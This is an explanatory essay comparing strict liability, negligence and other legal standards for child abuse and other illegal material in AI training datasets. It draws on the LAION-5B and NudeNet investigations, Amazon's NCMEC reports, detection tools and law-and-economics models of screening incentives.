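# Strict liability or due diligence for illegal material in AI training data

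## What do strict liability and due diligence mean for training data?

Strict liability and due diligence are two legal standards for deciding when a person or company is liable for a harm or a breach of the law. Under strict liability, defendants are liable however much care they took. Under a due diligence standard, usually called negligence in civil cases, they are liable only if they failed to take the precautions that the law or a reasonable person would require. The choice matters for artificial intelligence because developers train their models on billions of texts and images gathered from the web by programs. Some of this material is illegal, and there is far too much for people to review item by item. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, detected many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset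 that supplied training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Courts are starting to hear cases about the images such models produce. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material expands*, reported that new plaintiffs had joined a case against SpaceXAI and Stability AI, alleging that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children.

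One has to know who would be held liable before asking which standard should apply. Several organisations usually handle an item before it reaches a model, and they do quite different things with it.

### From a web page to a released model

Suppose someone posts a photograph of child abuse on an internet forum, under a harmless-looking caption. The first organisation to come across it is probably Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008 and gives its archive away. About once a month its program, CCBot, collects more than two billion pages. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a site owner can keep CCBot out by adding two lines to a file called robots.txt, but the child in the photograph has no such option. Common Crawl doesn't train commercial chatbots or image generators itself, but much of the industry starts with its archive. Common Crawl cites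 a Mozilla Foundation study which found that developers had trained at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 on filtered versions of its data.

The next party is the dataset publisher, which turns the raw archive into a training collection and releases it for others to use. LAION, a German nonprofit, is the best-documented case. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they searched Common Crawl's records for images with a text description and downloaded them using roughly 300 small cloud machines. They discarded very small files and very short captions. For the main filter, they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption fits a picture, and removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left just under six billion.

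The CLIP filter checks only how well an image matches its caption, so an illegal photograph with an accurate caption passes easily. Schuhmann and colleagues added a separate step, also based on CLIP, to remove illegal content. They attached a warning score to pornography and other offensive material, left users to decide whether to exclude it, and conceded that harmful images were likely to get through. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the builders of DataComp, a similar dataset, instead discarded the images and texts that their classifiers flagged as unsafe. A court applying a due diligence standard would have to decide whether either choice was good enough, whereas under strict liability the choice would not affect liability.

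LAION published a table of web addresses, captions and scores, without the images. LAION's *Questions, answered* stresses that any version containing images was made by other people, who rebuilt it with the tools provided. *LAION-400M* (2021), the predecessor of *LAION-5B*, lists among its released items software that downloads hundreds of millions of images from a list of addresses. Although LAION did not release the images, its machines had to download them to score them.

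The model developer then runs the list through such a tool and stores the pictures. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023), a study of copyright along the AI supply chain, notes that Stable Diffusion's training images came from LAION's links in this way. The photograph is now on the developer's own disks, unless the forum had already deleted it. Two companies that download images from the same list a year apart may therefore hold different ones. Thiel told 404 Media, in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that anyone who had downloaded all of LAION-5B had abuse material "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it".

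Training means showing the model each picture with its caption and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it learns how words and images go together. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann put the cost at six to eight figures in dollars. The result is a file of numbers that contains no photograph a person could open. Yet models sometimes memorise training items closely enough to reproduce them, which makes the legal status of the weights harder to settle. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, thinks that under US criminal law weights are probably not a "visual depiction" and so fall outside the ban on abuse images. In a copyright case about song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised, a Munich court held that memorisation amounted to a reproduction in the trained model, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song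 lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. Both views can be right, because weights can count as a copy under copyright law without meeting the criminal definition of a visual depiction.

The last step is release. A developer can upload the weights to a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that hosts models and datasets for others to download. This makes it an open-weight model, which anyone can run, alter or train further on new data. Or the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which makes it a closed model. If the photograph comes to light after release, the developer of a closed model can withdraw the model or replace it with a retrained one. An open-weight developer can't withdraw or replace the copies already on other people's machines. Thiel advised model hubs to stop offering old versions of Stable Diffusion that lack safeguards and that people often use for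 abusive images. Fortune (2023) described the aim as making one such version disappear from "all but the darkest corners of the internet", implying that some copies would remain.

A developer can release a model's weights without disclosing its training data. LAION (2024), announcing a cleaned version of LAION-5B, points out that the companies behind open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma keep their training data undisclosed, as do the makers of closed models. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026) likewise finds that most AI developers keep the exact make-up of their datasets secret. Outsiders could find abuse images in LAION-5B because LAION had published it. They cannot check a secret dataset in the same way, so the developers whose failings are best known may simply be the ones who let others inspect their data.

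Because so many parties are involved, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue for judging dataset creators separately from model trainers. That is a sensible starting point, but the two cannot be judged entirely separately. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), also on copyright, points out that a curator's decisions can change the liability of someone far along the chain, even if the two have never spoken.

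### What makes an item unlawful

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case, because the law forbids possession itself. No licence or consent can make it lawful for a developer to keep such material. Screening also works best for CSAM. Child protection organisations keep lists of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known abuse images, and a program can compare each file with the lists without a person opening it. This method, called hash matching, finds only images that someone has already found and listed.

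Intimate images of adults, by contrast, are unlawful when the person shown did not consent to their publication. Their legality also varies more by jurisdiction, as the Stanford report notes in a passage quoted by 404 Media. A picture posted by its subject can look exactly like one posted by a vengeful former partner, so the file itself doesn't show whether the subject consented.

Pirated works are illegal because they are copied without permission, and here too the same file can be legal in one place and illegal in another. Sometimes a statutory exception makes permission unnecessary. A German photographer sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency whose website contained a reservation of rights. He lost his appeal in December 2025. The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht explained in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025) that he lost partly because the reservation was not in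 the machine-readable form that German law requires, so the exception for automated text and data analysis covered the copying. Hogan Lovells, in *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*, lists the case as pending at the Federal Court of Justice.

Personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. An ordinary family photo can fail this test. In 2024 Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links that might expose private information about children, none of which led to images of abuse. LAION confirmed the problem for only some of the links but removed all that matched, and it handled these removals separately from its search for CSAM.

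A fifth kind of material is harmful but lawful, such as a page that explains how to break into a computer system. Developers may well want to leave it out, and Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann mention "toxic speech" among the things curators commonly filter. But storing it is legal in most countries, so developers there would not be liable for storing it under any standard. A claim could arise only from what the model later helps someone to do.

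For most of these categories, a developer cannot tell from the item alone whether it is illegal. It would also need to know where the item came from and on what terms. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that many datasets have no such record and that web scraping makes one hard to keep. These limits considerably affect what "reasonable care" could mean.

### The range of standards

Return to the photograph on the forum. The person in it, now an adult, sues a company that trained an image model on it.

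Under strict liability she must prove that the company used the photograph and that the use harmed her. She need not prove that the company was careless, and showing that it was careful does not help the company. This burden is lighter than under any other standard, but if the training set is secret she may still be unable to show that her photograph was in it. Harm can also be hard to trace. The Stanford report cautioned that abuse images in training data do not necessarily have a drastic influence on a model's output, but it said some influence was likely, especially from repeated copies, which reinforce the images of particular victims. She would not have to trace the harm if the law treated the unlawful copying itself as the wrong.

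Gupta has called for strict liability for releasing "unvetted web-scale data sources", meaning collections gathered automatically from the web and too large for people to review. If "unvetted" means that publishers who vet their data are not liable, the proposal is closer to strict liability with a compliance defence, which frees defendants who prove they followed set precautions.

With a due diligence defence, the claimant proves the same things as before, and the company must then prove that it took the required care. Suppose the rule requires developers to check every file against the recognised hash lists. If the company's logs show that it did so, it wins and the claimant bears the loss, even though the check missed the photograph because nobody had yet listed it. If the company skipped the check or kept no records of it, it loses.

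Canadian law has a similar rule, which it confusingly calls "strict liability". In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), a water pollution case, the Supreme Court of Canada created this category between offences that require a guilty mind and offences that allow no excuse. Strantz's *Beyond R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* explains that it allows a defence of due diligence. Once the prosecution has proved the act, the accused must show "all reasonable care", in the words of the Criminal Law Notebook, and so in effect must disprove negligence. Canadian lawyers use "absolute liability" for what other lawyers call strict liability. The Canadian defence is looser than a compliance defence because it depends on what was reasonable, not on a fixed list of steps.

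In ordinary negligence, the burden of proof stays with the claimant. Besides use and harm, she must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that proper care would have kept her photograph out. The two sides would then argue about when the company should have recognised the problem and what else it could have done. LAION's history illustrates how that argument might go. In its favour, LAION was a nonprofit with limited means, and it built filters against illegal content before it released anything. Against it, 404 Media reported that public chat messages showed LAION's leaders were aware as early as 2021 that abuse images might be getting into their datasets. LAION itself concluded in 2024 that filters alone were not reliable enough and that dataset builders should obtain hash lists from expert organisations. A court would have to decide whether a careful publisher would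 have reached the same conclusion in 2021, when it was harder to see than it is in hindsight.

Under the knowledge standard, the claimant must prove still more: that the company knew of the illegal photograph, or that someone told it and it did not act. A general suspicion that six billion images must include some illegal ones may not be enough, and much can depend on how specific a court requires the knowledge to be. If she sends the company the exact address of the photograph, it can no longer plead ignorance for leaving the file in place.

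Immunity is at the mild end, where the claimant loses even if she proves that the defendant knew about the material. Childlight, a child protection research institute, notes that online platforms in the United States are protected from civil liability for what their users post. A model hub that hosts a stranger's dataset at least resembles such a platform, but a company that picked and downloaded the data itself is much harder to describe that way. Many of these protections are conditional. Lawyers call them safe harbours, and they apply only while the defendant meets the stated conditions, such as removing material on notice.

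### Criminal, civil and regulatory liability

A single developer can face several of these standards at once over the same photograph, because different parts of the law have different purposes. Criminal law is meant to punish. The state brings the case and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean prison, so legislators usually require a guilty mind. The US offence, for example, applies to anyone who "knowingly" receives or distributes child pornography (PolicyRisk, *Title 18, §2252A*). German law also requires intent. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mojica Hanke et al., 2026) found that when users generate such images, independent developers, researchers and company representatives may also face charges. According to Haimerl's (2026) summary of the study, they must have acted with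 knowledge and intent, such as by knowingly letting users create abuse images and taking no countermeasures.

Civil law moves a loss from one party to another. The victim brings the case and normally has to show only that her account is more likely than not to be true. Because nobody goes to prison, it seems less unjust to hold a company liable for a mistake, or even for an accident. One statute can create both criminal and civil liability. Section 2252A also lets victims sue for injunctions, damages and costs over the conduct it makes criminal, so a victim who sues under it must still prove that the defendant acted knowingly, though only to the lower civil standard. If she sues in negligence instead, she does not have to prove knowledge.

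Regulatory liability doesn't require a victim. An authority fines a company, or orders it to change its practice, for breaking a rule about how it must operate. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though Clifford Chance considers the scope of such transparency duties uncertain. A company that publishes no summary is in breach even if every image it holds is lawful, and it can comply fully while still having the photograph on its disks.

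A prosecutor may drop a case for lack of evidence that anyone at the company knew about the illegal material, while the victim wins damages on the same facts because the company never ran a hash check. Claimants who can allege knowledge still have good reason to do so, even where carelessness would be enough. Plaintiffs in a proposed class action in California, which Law360 reported in *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, accuse xAI of knowingly allowing its chatbot Grok to create abuse images and of feeding them back into its training. If they can prove that, it will hardly matter whether the court requires knowledge or only carelessness.

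## How much illegal material has been found in training data?

Almost all published counts of illegal items in training data are of CSAM, because hash lists make it the easiest kind to search for. Thiel also found many intimate images in LAION-5B that were probably published without their subjects' consent, but he gave no figure for them.

### The search of LAION-5B

People who worked with LAION-5B had mentioned suspicious captions and pictures for some time, but nobody had measured the problem until Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began investigating it in September 2023. According to Fortune, another researcher had tipped him off after noticing keywords in the image descriptions. Thiel submitted a first sample to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with a database of known abuse images, and got no matches.

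In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second by default. At that speed, checking all 5.8 billion entries in LAION-5B would have taken some 37 years, so he started with those most likely to be illegal, judging by their captions and the warning scores LAION had attached. PhotoDNA fetched each picture from its web address, so Stanford's machines never downloaded it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity with permission to view such material, then looked at the matches and removed mistakes. Thiel next searched the dataset for entries that resembled the confirmed ones, a search that would have gone badly wrong if an unrelated photo had been left among them. This gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.

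To find unlisted images, Thiel used a classifier, which estimates how likely an unfamiliar image is to be CSAM, and sent the highest-scoring images to the Canadian Centre. He also compared the fingerprints stored in LAION's files with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of suspected CSAM. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the researchers did not view abuse content themselves and that some of the images came from mainstream social media sites.

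The search turned up 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside parties confirmed 1,008, as 404 Media reported. The confirmed figure is a minimum, though news coverage often treated it as the total number of abuse images in LAION-5B. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) put the number of entries examined at just over 32 million, about half a percent of the dataset. Multiplying by 200 to estimate the total would be wrong, because Thiel had deliberately picked the most suspicious half percent. About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, and he thought the share was probably higher for abuse images. He put the undercount from dead links alone at 30 to 50%. His guess, which he called a "gut feeling", was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

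### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. It complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. In its withdrawal notice, LAION (2023) also mentioned a conversation with Hamburg's data protection commissioner and acknowledged that EU data protection law required immediate deletion of the material.

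LAION took another eight months to produce a corrected dataset. One obstacle was that if it deleted only the illegal links from the public file, anyone could find them by comparing the old file with the new one. Thiel had run into the same problem and doubted that removing the links would ever be enough. LAION therefore deleted about 65 million entries together, selected using suspicious captions and high pornography scores, to hide the few thousand matches among millions of others.

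To find the matches, LAION used hashes of its images that it had computed in early 2023 to stop outsiders from slipping altered pictures into the dataset. It could compare these with its partners' lists without opening any links. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, supplied 2.2 million hashes, which produced 18 matches. The Canadian Centre supplied 14 million, which produced 1,129, and Thiel added 3,114 from his own search, which produced 1,714. After allowing for overlaps, LAION removed 2,236 links and released the remaining 5.5 billion pairs as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024.

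A publisher that checked only the IWF list would have found fewer than 1% of the links that LAION eventually removed, but could still have truthfully said that it used a recognised list. If the law required hash matching as part of due diligence, it would therefore need to specify which lists to check, and probably more than one.

LAION called 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to CSAM known to its partners. It reasoned that about 1,200 of those links were probably dead and that its result refuted claims of many thousands. The argument holds for exact copies of listed images, but LAION's comparison would have missed resized copies and anything its partners had never seen. Developers who downloaded the images while the links still worked may also still have them.

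### A smaller dataset with a far higher rate

In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published a second investigation, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. It covered NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. Using image matching and manual review, the Centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abuse or exploitation material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the Centre could identify or already knew. The Centre didn't search for material that was new to it.

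The Canadian Centre's count amounts to about one in a thousand NudeNet images, while LAION removed roughly one in 2.6 million links from LAION-5B. Part of the gap is explained by the sources, since NudeNet's images came partly from pornography sites and LAION-5B drew on the web at large. The methods also differed, because the Canadian Centre looked at images and counted a wider category. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a dataset's origin is a better indicator of the risk to a developer than its size.

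The Centre also found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model, so many researchers relied on the dataset without necessarily holding its images. Lloyd Richardson, the Centre's director of technology, blamed a "lack of due diligence" and called the problem "largely preventable". He has a strong case for images already on the hotlines' lists, because the dataset had been available for download since June 2019.

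### What the tools can and cannot find

Hash matching comes in two forms. A cryptographic hash, the kind LAION used, identifies exact copies. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, so false alarms are extremely rare but altered copies get through. A perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA's, stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The operator decides how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

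Both forms depend on a list of known hashes. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* states that its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash, and that by the end of 2025 it was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. These reviews make the list reliable, but a newly made image can circulate for a long time before anyone adds its hash.

Classifiers can find unlisted images, but they make more mistakes. Some developers train them on real abuse images, under arrangements with a hotline. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which doesn't require illegal training material. Tech Policy Press notes that the combined method can miss abuse images in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit.

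Until recently, developers choosing a classifier had almost no published error rates to go by. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier trained with NCMEC's help and reported how well it performed. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point to a serious weakness in the results. The main signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Other makers publish no such figures, so their classifiers may be better or worse. Developers can't easily test the classifiers themselves, because the law generally forbids them to hold the images they would need.

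Even a very accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when illegal material is rare enough. Suppose a developer scans 5 billion images, of which 5,000 are illegal, with a tool that detects 90% of the illegal images and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 lawful ones. The tool finds 4,500 illegal images and misses 500. It also flags about 50,000 lawful images, so only about 8% of its roughly 54,500 alarms are correct.

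In general, if *p* is the share of illegal images, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then the share of correct alarms is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is one in a million. If the developer ran the same tool on a collection in which one image in a thousand was illegal, about NudeNet's rate, 99% of its alarms would be correct. So a good result on one kind of data may not hold for another. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the new classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. A company scanning billions of ordinary web pictures should expect a much lower share of its flags to be correct.

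False alarms do the developer little harm as long as it simply deletes whatever the tool flags. In the example, it would lose about 0.001% of its data. False alarms become a problem when a person has to look at the flagged images or when the developer reports them all.

### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before training its models. It removed everything its tool flagged and reported it all to NCMEC's CyberTipline, the hotline to which US companies must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of. NCMEC received about 380,000 of these reports from Amazon in the first half of the year.

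The public first heard of reports of abuse images in training data as evidence that AI-generated images were spreading. In July 2025 the New York Times wrote that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images "flooding the internet". Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the confusion to the reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" checkbox. A company might tick it for an image that a model had produced, for a user's request, or for a decades-old photograph found in training data. A press release for a US Senate bill on illegal material in training data cited the article as proof that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

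In January 2026, an Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, republished in The Star). Amazon had compared its training data with hashes of known abuse images, using an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives. Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in that half-year had therefore involved no AI-generated images. NCMEC told her that it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

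After human review, Amazon stated that only 4,376 of its 1,098,047 training-data reports for 2025 were CSAM, and it retracted the rest. Some 99.6% of the reports were false alarms, a much higher share than in the example above. If "billions" of items means fewer than ten billion, between one in half a million and one in two million items were verified as CSAM, which is quite close to LAION's rate. Amazon was looking for known material, so its count also leaves out anything unlisted.

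The reports were of little use to investigators even where they were correct. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that they contained almost nothing about where an image had come from, so her staff couldn't trace it or get it taken down. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't even include the file or its hash. Amazon said it did not have the necessary data "because of how this data is sourced". Yet it later gave NCMEC web addresses for the images it had verified, so at least some of the missing information was recoverable. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved considerably in early 2026.

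Other developers also scan their data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported potential CSAM. Meta would not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. An NCMEC official described the other companies' reports as "a handful", but NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later put the number at more than 12,000 for 2025, based on how the companies labelled them. It is unknown how many of these would remain after a review like Amazon's.

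*Position*, a 2026 paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues for a leading machine learning conference, repeats the misreading even after its correction, citing more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" for the first half of 2025. AI-generated abuse images are nevertheless a growing problem. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that the IWF found 6,310 of them in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. But a legislator who wants to know how much CSAM is in training data should start from Amazon's figure of 4,376 rather than its figure of a million.

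### Do the images change what a model can produce?

A few thousand images among billions are probably too few to affect a model's general abilities, but the Stanford report predicted they would have some influence. A lawsuit against xAI goes further, alleging that Grok recreated the abuse of real victims after training on their images, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026).

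Such an effect is hard to prove mainly because image models can combine things they have only seen separately. Kale and colleagues trained models on pictures of blonde people and on separate pictures of people wearing glasses, and the models could then generate blonde people in glasses without having seen any. A model that has learned from lawful pornography and ordinary pictures of children may combine those as well. Thiel himself attributed the abilities of the early Stable Diffusion models to a combination of factors, including explicit images of adults and ordinary images of children.

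Some child protection groups therefore recommend removing all images of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this might work, using children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for the combination of children and sexual content. It compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. The best method found 94% of the pictures with children, which would leave millions of them in a web-scale dataset, and wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. The researchers then trained image models on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering made pictures of children wearing glasses somewhat harder to produce, but they were still easy to produce, and further training could undo the protection entirely. They concluded that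 current filters give closed models limited protection and open-weight models none.

A claimant will therefore struggle to prove that a developer's failure to remove abuse images made its model dangerous, since the model might have been able to produce the same output without them. Kale and colleagues also list as an open problem whether removing, say, 99.9% of the illegal images would keep a model from learning to produce more. Researchers in the United States cannot legally test this directly, because generating such images is a crime even for research, and the best evidence so far comes from studying pictures of people wearing glasses instead.

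## How does each standard change what a developer does?

No tool finds every illegal image in a web-scale dataset, and each further check tends to cost more and find less. A developer has to stop checking at some point, and the liability standard affects when, because it determines who pays for the images that the checks miss. Lawyers and economists worked out most of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s with drivers and pedestrians in mind, and much of it applies to training data.

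### Care, activity and expected harm

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York, drifted against a tanker and sank after the tanker's propeller made a hole in her hull. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The man in charge of her had gone ashore 21 hours before she broke loose. Was her owner careless? Judge Learned Hand answered in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) that it depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

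*B* < *P* × *L*.

The right-hand side is the expected harm, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. A one in a hundred chance of losing $1 million is an expected harm of $10,000, so a precaution that would remove the risk is worth taking if it costs less than that. Hand decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

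The economist Steven Shavell, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), separated two decisions that Hand's test runs together. Care is whatever makes an activity safer each time someone does it, such as driving slowly or screening a dataset. The activity level is how much of it they do: how many miles they drive, or how many web-scale datasets they train on. Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), writes *x* for the money spent on care, *p*(*x*) for the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* for the harm. The social cost of doing the activity once is then

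*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

and the best level of care, *x*\*, is the one that makes this sum smallest. If someone does the activity *z* times and gains *b*(*z*) from it, the net benefit to society is

*b*(*z*) − *z*(*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*).

Under strict liability the injurer pays for both the care and the harm, so its costs are the same as society's and it chooses *x*\*. Under negligence, if the courts require exactly *x*\*, an injurer that takes that much care pays only *x*\*. One that takes less pays *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is always more, so the injurer again chooses *x*\*. Both results assume that victims can do nothing to prevent the accident, which is true of a child whose photograph ends up in a dataset.

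### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to train an image model on a web-scale dataset and can screen the data in four ways. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars. Expected harm covers all the harm to victims from illegal material that the screening misses. The last column assumes that courts require the third option.

| Screening | Cost of care | Expected harm | Social cost, which the developer pays under strict liability | What the developer pays under negligence |
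|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hash matching | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Hash matching, classifiers and human review | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Exhaustive review | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9 |

The third option, hash matching plus classifiers and review, is best, with a social cost of 4 million. Hand's test leads to the same result if a court applies it one step at a time. Hash matching costs 1 million and prevents 6 million of harm. Classifiers and review cost another 2 million and prevent another 3 million, but exhaustive review would cost 6 million more to prevent another half a million. A court that compared exhaustive review only with doing nothing would wrongly require it, because the total cost of 9 million is less than the 9.5 million of harm prevented.

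The developer picks the third option under both standards because it has the lowest figure in each column, 4 million under strict liability and 3 million under negligence. But the remaining 1 million of harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

### When victims cannot trace the harm

So far every victim has found the right developer and proved the case. With training data this is unrealistic, because datasets are often secret and their effect on a model is hard to prove. Suppose victims manage to trace only one harm in ten. The developer's expected damages fall by nine tenths, and its costs (again in millions) become:

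| Screening | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Hash matching | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Hash matching, classifiers and human review | 3.1 | 3 |
| Exhaustive review | 9.05 | 9 |

Not screening is now the developer's cheapest choice under either standard, although it leaves victims with 10 million of harm, so changing from negligence to strict liability would not make the developer screen.

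The outcome can be the same even when victims trace more than a tenth of the harm. Hash matching becomes worthwhile for the developer once victims trace more than a sixth, but the developer adds classifiers and review only when they trace more than half under negligence, or more than two thirds under strict liability. Negligence does slightly better here because a developer that takes proper care owes no damages, whereas under strict liability proper care only makes damages less likely.

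Courts can make the problem worse because, according to Shavell's survey, they traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it is more than 50% likely to have caused the harm. If ten developers trained models on the same photograph, and each model is equally likely to have produced an abusive image based on it, each developer is 10% likely to be responsible and none is held liable. Under proportional liability, each would instead pay a tenth of the damages. This can restore the right incentives, but the court has to estimate how likely each developer was to have caused the harm, and the developers hold most of the evidence.

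Higher damages are another remedy. If a defendant pays for only a fraction *q* of the harm it causes, multiplying damages by 1/*q* makes its expected payment equal the full harm. In the example, courts would award ten times the harm, although a smaller multiple would restore screening, just over five under negligence and about seven under strict liability. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award more than the actual harm only when the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. A developer with a secret dataset plainly has such a chance.

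A regulator can fine a developer without waiting for a victim to appear. Suppose it fines anyone who does less than the third option. Under negligence, doing nothing now costs 1 million plus the expected fine, while complying costs 3 million, so an expected fine above 2 million restores the incentive to screen properly. Under strict liability, the expected fine must exceed 2.1 million, because a developer that complies still expects to pay 0.1 million in damages. If the regulator inspects one developer in twenty, the actual fine must exceed 40 million under negligence, or 42 million under strict liability. The fine must also apply to developers that use hash matching alone. If it applied only to those that did nothing, they would match hashes and do nothing more.

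### Whether to train at all

In Shavell's model, strict liability has one clear advantage, which is that it better controls the activity level, here whether a developer trains a model at all. If victims again trace all the harm, a developer that screens properly pays 3 million under negligence and 4 million under strict liability, and it trains the model only if it expects to gain more than it pays. A model worth 3.5 million to its developer therefore goes ahead under negligence, although it costs society 4 million.

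Shavell's 1980 article describes careful drivers who go for a drive on a whim, ignoring the risk that remains however well they drive. Similarly, a developer might add another billion scraped images because they could help the model a little and it has already paid for a good filter. A court could in principle ask whether the model needed those images, but that is very hard to judge, and negligence cases are mostly about how carefully someone acted, not how much they did.

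Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to take precautions that courts can't observe, such as following up remarks about suspicious captions, like those made about LAION-5B. How seriously staff take such remarks probably matters a good deal, but it is hard to write into a standard of care.

However, this advantage depends on how many harms victims trace. If they trace only one in ten, and a fine ensures that the developer screens properly, the developer pays 3.1 million under strict liability and 3 million under negligence, so it will train almost the same models under either standard.

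It also depends on the developer's gain being a fair measure of the model's worth. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people. If the model that earns its developer 3.5 million is worth 20 million to users and researchers, strict liability stops a project that should have gone ahead. This matters most for developers who give their models away.

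### Developers that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of 30,000 dollars will treat a possible liability of 100,000 as if it were 30,000. Rare harms that lead to very large claims are therefore the hardest to deter. Suppose the 10 million of expected harm in the example is a one in a hundred chance of claims worth a billion, and that screening reduces that chance. For a developer with assets of 100 million, doing nothing has an expected cost of only 1 million, the same as when victims traced one harm in ten. A developer would choose the third option under negligence only if it had more than about 500 million, and under strict liability only if it had more than about 670 million.

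Shavell shows that, in general, limited assets weaken the incentive to take care under both standards, but less under negligence, where proper care removes the liability. So strict liability may do less than negligence would to improve screening by small dataset publishers, although it might look like the tougher rule.

Lawyers often group defendants who can't pay with defendants who are never found. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* argues that the two need separate treatment. Training data illustrates the difference. A large company with a secret dataset can pay but may never face a claim. A small nonprofit that publishes its dataset is easy to find but may have little money. Multiplying damages by ten would worry the company but make hardly any difference to the nonprofit.

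Shavell considers compulsory insurance for those who can't pay. It works well if insurers can see how careful a client is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, it makes matters worse, because the insured no longer risk their own assets. An insurer could check a developer's hash-matching logs quite easily, but would find it harder to tell how attentively reviewers looked at flagged images. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which deals with frontier AI developers, takes no position on the best standard, but argues that if insurers are very good at reducing a kind of harm, that is a reason to make developers more liable for it.

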